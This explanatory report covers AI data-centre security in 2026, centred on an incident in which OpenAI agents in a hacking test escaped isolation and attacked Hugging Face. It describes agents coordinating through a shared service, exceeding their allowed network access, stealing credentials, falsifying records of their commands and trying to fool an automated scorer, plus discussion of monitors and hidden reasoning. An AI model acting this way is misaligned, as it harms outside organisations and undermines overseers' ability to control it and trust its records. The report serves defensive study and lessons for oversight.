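AI chips prove their identity with digital signatures, which on current chips generally use elliptic-curve mathematics. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that these signatures, like other public-key methods, depend on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but have never proved to be hard. The Rupture Brief noted that the labs did not say whether the weaknesses extend to elliptic curves, which bitcoin also uses.

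The attack in *TEE.fail* required attaching a device to a server to extract its signing key. An attacker who could calculate that key from public information could sign a false attestation report from anywhere and use it to request the key to the weights.

When a key management system sends a server the key to a model's weights, it encrypts that key with the server's public key. An attacker can record this message now, copy the encrypted weights, and store both until they find a way to decrypt the message. The message would be the easier target because AES, which commonly protects large files like the weights, is still safe as far as is publicly known.

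Both labs now plan to move to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier. They can replace key-exchange software fairly quickly, but not a signing key fused into a GPU at the factory if the chip supports only the old kind of signature. GPUs installed in January 2027 could still be in use in late 2029 or 2030, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long chips stay useful for frontier work.

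Until then, a lab could require a second signature from a separate security chip that uses one of the new standards, and release keys only to machines on a list it keeps itself. The labs that found the weaknesses know which of their old keys to replace first, but a smaller company that rents the same GPUs doesn't, so it has to plan as if all its keys were at risk.

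## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident show about working with outsiders?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skill got out of an isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had to work with Hugging Face as well as a software maker, a security firm and two research groups. Labs and outsiders usually cooperate in private, but several long public accounts of this case show fairly well who knew what and when.

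### From the first warnings to the published reports

The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to a hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
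| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service, and shuts it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw to JFrog, which makes the service's software |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
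| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed account, and OpenAI names its outside advisers |
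| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face. By 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July break-in did not know about the messages or see why they mattered.

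The response in early July dealt more with the software than with the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a login that many workloads shared, and blocked the route the agents had used. It then restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged a pattern that led staff to the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The company also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder.

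Hugging Face used an open-weight model running on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. In its disclosure, the company considered that the agents might be using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any, but not that they might be part of a lab's own test.

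On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

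Each company held half the evidence. If they had compared technical details when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner. That might have prevented the worst of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which was still under way. It would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut the attackers off on 13 July.

Reporting deadlines like those in the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its models had done. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out and told the public a day later.

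### What each organisation could see

| Organisation | What it examined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers and records | Could not see inside OpenAI |
| JFrog | Flaws in its software | Its task was repair, not explaining the agents' behaviour |
| CrowdStrike | The models' actions at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and effects on others | OpenAI's report does not set out its findings separately |
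| METR and Redwood Research | The agents' messages, actions and written reasoning | OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential details |

JFrog's work probably helped the largest number of other companies, because many of them run the same software. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) appeared on 27 July, and the next day Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. JFrog and OpenAI reproduced the flaws together and checked the repairs. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended, but it couldn't contain the agents. The 6 July notice covered one flaw, and the agents went on to exploit others.

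CrowdStrike, a security firm, had a broader view. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said outside advisers including CrowdStrike had been checking its understanding of the attack since the early days of the response. According to the later report, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, as companies often do to keep an investigation confidential. The report says CrowdStrike validated "key findings" but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell which statements the firm checked or whether it disagreed with any.

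The assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, is much easier to judge because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the findings and the terms on which the investigators worked. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent parts of six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning.

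### Why two days were not enough

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 records that OpenAI had selected, and received roughly 200 more after asking for a broader set. To test how complete the collection was, they took 100 random messages between agents, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their records for the agents that had written them. They found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the records covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

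OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 records chosen with a simple search that the investigators could check. They already had some of these records. The same test now showed that the agents in the records had written well over 95% of the messages. The final count was roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

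The new records also showed that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which the investigators had missed. At least 96 of the 1,300 records contained such forgeries, and all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. If the investigation had ended after two days, the investigators would have reported much less and had a poor idea of how much was missing. Future agreements should let outsiders test whether their data is complete and give them time to ask for more.

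The two August reports also seem to conflict over the forgeries. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the records that its graders and monitors see, while METR found altered results in the records OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but OpenAI didn't explain this in its report. METR had not seen that report before publication, and its job did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

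### What the outsiders changed

The investigators corrected the public explanation of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents spent most of their effort trying to get an automated scorer to accept those answers as honestly obtained, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

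The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to fool a check that they wrongly believed was part of OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, agrees that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, but the technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters for defence because an organisation that holds nothing an agent needs can still be attacked if the agent believes otherwise.

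### What OpenAI still controlled

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for repair, and its investigation. METR and Redwood therefore had no mandate to ask why the warnings in May and June hadn't stopped the tests.

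OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text, which helps readers judge whether a key finding might be missing.

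The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admits it knew it risked discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission bears out Bak-Coleman's warning about unpaid evaluators who want to be invited back.

Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They could not read all 1,300 records themselves because many were millions of tokens long. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible check, although OpenAI would have had to give that model access to its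 confidential records.

The investigators also could not query the main model, an internal research prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again or do something worse.

### The demand for openness

OpenAI's first announcement did not satisfy many people. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete.

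ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the attack so that others could study them. He also asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences.

Hugging Face published its account first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted its 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. Hugging Face later corrected how long the attack had lasted and what it had said about third parties, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). Publishing early and correcting mistakes openly still gave other defenders usable information a month before OpenAI's full report.

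OpenAI eventually met much of the demand for details. In its Black Hat talk, it traced the problem to May, and it published a technical report 36 days after the public admission. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) objected that the report contained no code and did not reproduce the instructions the agents had received. Leaving out the code is defensible because it could help someone repeat the attack. The instructions would have been safer to publish and would have helped others judge how far the test encouraged the behaviour. METR only summarised the instructions, reporting that agents were told to solve each task in one permitted way.

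The outcome of the request for computing resources is less clear. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's investigation and gave the company access to models for defensive security work, but neither OpenAI's August report nor the accompanying post mentions the $100 million.

### Changes to the research clusters

OpenAI first made emergency changes. On 20 July it blocked the hacking test completely and cut back its research systems' outside connections. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the main model and with models derived from it. The broader programme that followed was only partly finished when OpenAI described it on 26 August.

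| Change | State on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workload isolation | High-risk code had to run in separate virtual machines, and OpenAI was still adding stronger sandboxes |
| Network isolation | OpenAI had built new barriers for high-risk work and was still narrowing outside access across its research clusters |
| Continuous testing | Security teams had begun assessments, and OpenAI was developing tools to let its models run them continuously |
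| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Required for training by trial and error and for evaluations, when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Emergency shutdown | Staff could pause a run, but a company-wide shutdown tool was still in development |
| Training | Smaller runs had resumed, while the largest planned run remained on hold |

The new barriers are meant to work independently, so that breaking into one service no longer gives an agent a route to the internet. This addresses the July failure, when a service that agents needed to install software also had an outside connection. OpenAI also calls "least privilege", giving each program only the access it needs, a vital principle, but its published plan is much more specific about networks and sandboxes than about removing permissions that programs hold all the time.

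The incident was only one reason for these changes. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have hacking abilities in the most dangerous category of its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events. In its response to the finding, the company said it had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules, and it promised stronger encryption and protection for model weights. It is therefore hard to tell which changes the July attack alone would have caused.

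Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI was using smaller runs to test its safeguards in the meantime. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that monitoring requires extra compute, estimated at 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

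### Would the new rules have worked?

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack. Fortune cited research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

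In June, staff received a warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue, so a better alert would not have been enough. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 19 July, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen access to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring, and they later gained administrator control of a research cluster. If the 30-minute limit had applied to that alert, staff would have had to pause the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights, but it does not say whether any of the secrets could have helped someone reach them.

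OpenAI has been fairly candid about its slow response. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to earlier action, and the post published the same day says they "should have". But as of 26 August, the company was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings. An outside investigator with access to the on-call records and the people involved could find out why staff let the June test continue, and publish the answer without revealing any software flaw.

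### When the model under test is the attacker

Labs test a model's hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, because the safeguards might hide what the model can do without them. Switching them off also makes the test riskier. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and controls could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The surrounding cluster therefore has to contain the model without relying on those safeguards.

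OpenAI ran the test to find out how strong its safeguards needed to be, but the isolation around the test already had to withstand a model whose ability OpenAI had not yet measured. A cautious lab would assume that the new model is at least somewhat better at hacking than any it has tested before, start with a few closely watched agents, and add more only if the isolation holds. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, according to METR, and gave some of them impossible tasks.

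Agents can also defeat a plan that treats each one as a separate intruder by working together. The agents on the message board shared credentials, divided up the work and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Limits on a single agent's time or computing power are much less effective if another agent can continue from its notes. Shared services inside a cluster need the same scrutiny as the cluster's internet connection, especially those that let one workload leave data for another.

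Outside testers face the same danger when they run a lab's model on their own machines. An agreement for outside testing should settle who can stop a run at night, whom to call if the model reaches another company's systems, and which records each side will keep. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work most of this out after the attack, helped by a chance match between two lists of stolen credentials.

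## Can AI models do the defending, and who may use them?

In July 2026, Hugging Face used AI models to spot the intrusion and then to work out what the agents had done. This analysis involved putting the logged events in order, tracing the stolen credentials and separating real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says it took hours instead of the usual days.

Defenders often receive the warning they need and miss it. In a test published in August 2026, a red team from CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water company caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At a government services body, staff missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones, and the testers read the security team's email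 to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

The accounts differ on how much the quick response achieved. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) says the response stopped the attempts from going further, while IntelFusions says the testers took over both organisations' Windows domains. A model that sorts alarms would help most at the second organisation, but someone still has to act on the result. OpenAI's staff traced a real alert in June and let the test continue.

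### More flaws than people can fix

Models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. In Anthropic's programme for open-source software, outside security firms check the possible flaws Claude finds and report the real ones to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) notes that maintainers are receiving more reports than before. Large companies have the same problem. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in May to discuss flaws a new Anthropic model had found in Microsoft's code, and that the company was struggling to fix them fast enough. Once a fix is released, cluster operators still have to install it, which adds a second delay.

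Some of the worst flaws in a shared cluster are logic bugs, which make software break the unwritten rules of how it should work. They don't cause crashes, so tools that look for crashes miss them. One example is the dashboard key that retrieved every customer's figures in the SemiAnalysis tests. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. That is encouraging for small cloud companies, which can't build elaborate tools of their own.

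Models can also test a cluster's barriers continuously, as OpenAI plans to do. But the testing model itself needs strict limits, because OpenAI's July attack began as a hacking test.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to take experts years.

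The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watch for crashes.

1. The team took existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.
2. An automatic process turned each test into a rule. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program obeys the rule. Where it found a bug, it prepared a fix.
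4. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified the reasoning.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test feeds data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

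The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 for each instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but people don't need to read them if the checker is sound and the rule is the right one.

The proofs cover only the tested entry points, not everything a library can do. They also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few data centre servers use, so an operator running the same library on Intel or AMD processors would need new proofs. According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), code that a program loads as it starts, or hardware faults. A Rowhammer attack could therefore still flip a bit in the memory of a proven program.

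Choosing the rule is now the harder part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof covers only its own model of the software and its own specification of what the software should do. They write for a company that sells verification, but independent evidence supports their point. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for writing proven code and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all 80.

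### Which cluster software could come next?

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs that have fewer than 200,000 lines of code, and having a definite plan for getting people to adopt the formally verified version. The best candidates in a cluster are small programs that have simple rules and read data from untrusted sources.

| Software | A rule worth proving | Main obstacle |
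|---|---|---|
| Reader for attestation reports | No report can crash it or corrupt its memory | Few, as this is close to what Claude has proved |
| Release controller for a secure inference data centre | No answer leaves without a matching question | Someone has to build it first |
| Firmware for server management | No message gives control without a valid login | The code is often secret |
| Tools that connect containers to GPUs | No container can make the host run its code | The rule is hard to state fully |
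| Hypervisors and GPU drivers | No tenant can read another's memory | Large programs with many threads, closely tied to hardware |

In one case relevant to clusters, Claude has already proved more than that code doesn't crash. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published description. The lower rows of the table need this stronger kind of proof. The flaw Wiz found in NVIDIA's container software came from how the software handled a setting, so a proof that it never crashes probably wouldn't have ruled out the flaw.

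Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs about software easy to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois specialises in such proofs and has an interest in the idea. This may well work for some small components, but a cluster also runs a lot of software that nobody has proved anything about.

### Breaking into a hardened network

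In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run and without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate way in.

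The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Progress has been very fast. In May, infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026) reported that the best model had completed a simulated attack on an earlier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

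Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack: the model's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Of the three, the missing security team probably matters most for a well-run cluster. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but passed only 52% of the detection-evasion tests, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with the British result, but the two organisations may define hardening differently, and the head start may have helped.

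The institute's conditions, with the safeguards switched off, are fairly realistic for an attack with a stolen model, or for a model that escapes during a lab's own hacking tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who stole the weights could remove most of that protection.

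### How fast do clusters need patches?

Gekker and colleagues propose a two-week deadline for urgent repairs of problems found by red teams. That now looks long for systems that attackers can reach, because GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out 21 attacks of median length in that time, one after another, for about $3,500.

Attackers also need less skill to exploit a known flaw. Anthropic gave its models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A machine without the latest patch is therefore at much greater risk than it was a year ago.

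Operators should probably aim to patch gateways, login systems and exposed management tools within hours. Patches for drivers deep inside a training cluster can wait a little longer if strong barriers protect them. But patches close only the flaws that someone has reported, and the models found their own way into Zero Energy, so operators also need to detect intruders and isolate the affected machines. If staff had done that within 20 minutes, as at the water company, even the fastest run would still have needed almost five more hours.

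### Who gets the strongest models?

Labs want defenders to find flaws before attackers do, so they give selected organisations models that the public can't use or that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI runs a scheme for vetted users called Trusted Access for Cyber and a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak had two levels as of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

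| Programme | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Companies that Anthropic selects, including Microsoft | A leading model that looks for flaws in their code |
| Open-source scanner (Anthropic) | Open-source projects that opt in | A search for flaws |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Vetted defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Vetted defenders who do advanced research | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far less |

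The two Daybreak levels differ much more than their descriptions suggest. In tests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login. The Blue version responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the outer safeguards barely changed the response rate, so most of the refusals must come from the model's own training. Defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable therefore need the Red level.

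These programmes suit large companies and established security teams better than a small cloud company whose cluster is under attack at the weekend. OpenAI lets firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build the models into their own products, so their customers get some of the benefit. The labs still decide who counts as a defender. Few outsiders can judge those decisions, and a company that sells a rival model might worry about depending on them.

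Public results are also limited. The Microsoft case suggests that Glasswing finds many real flaws, but these findings protect a cluster only after someone writes and installs the fixes. Funding repairs may now help more than giving another team access to look for flaws.

### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack on its systems with leading models hosted by other companies. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company.

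When NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, it cited this as proof that defenders need open models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to choose and test a model for their own hardware before an incident. It says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Better vetting could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined a suitable programme in advance, but privacy would still have been a problem because the company would have had to send passwords and attack records to an outside firm. One such firm owned the models that had attacked Hugging Face. This is a strong argument for having some capable open models.

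This is a weaker argument for releasing the weights of the most powerful models. GLM 5.2 was good enough to read the logs, whereas breaking into Zero Energy took a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. An open model that strong might improve log analysis only a little but help attackers a great deal. It would be more useful to defenders for finding unknown flaws, though they could also use such a model for that through a restricted programme.

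Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Amodei's main objection to open models is that nobody can withdraw or update weights after their release. OpenAI could shut down the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody could have shut down an open model, because strangers would already have had copies on their machines. NVIDIA replies that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from getting powerful AI. The July attack partly supports this, since a closed model carried it out.

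Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells more chips when more models exist. But money does not fully explain the dispute, because OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter supporting open models and Anthropic did not.

Restricting the strongest models mainly delays wider access to their hacking ability. The AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warns that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If the 2025 gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between May and September 2027. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, by most assessments, China will match the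 new frontier models' hacking ability in slightly less than a year, if it has not already.

A cluster operator can use those months to install overdue patches, close open management networks and practise an investigation with a model that runs on the operator's own machines. Those machines should be outside the cluster the model protects, because an intruder who controls the cluster could otherwise switch the model off or read its conclusions.
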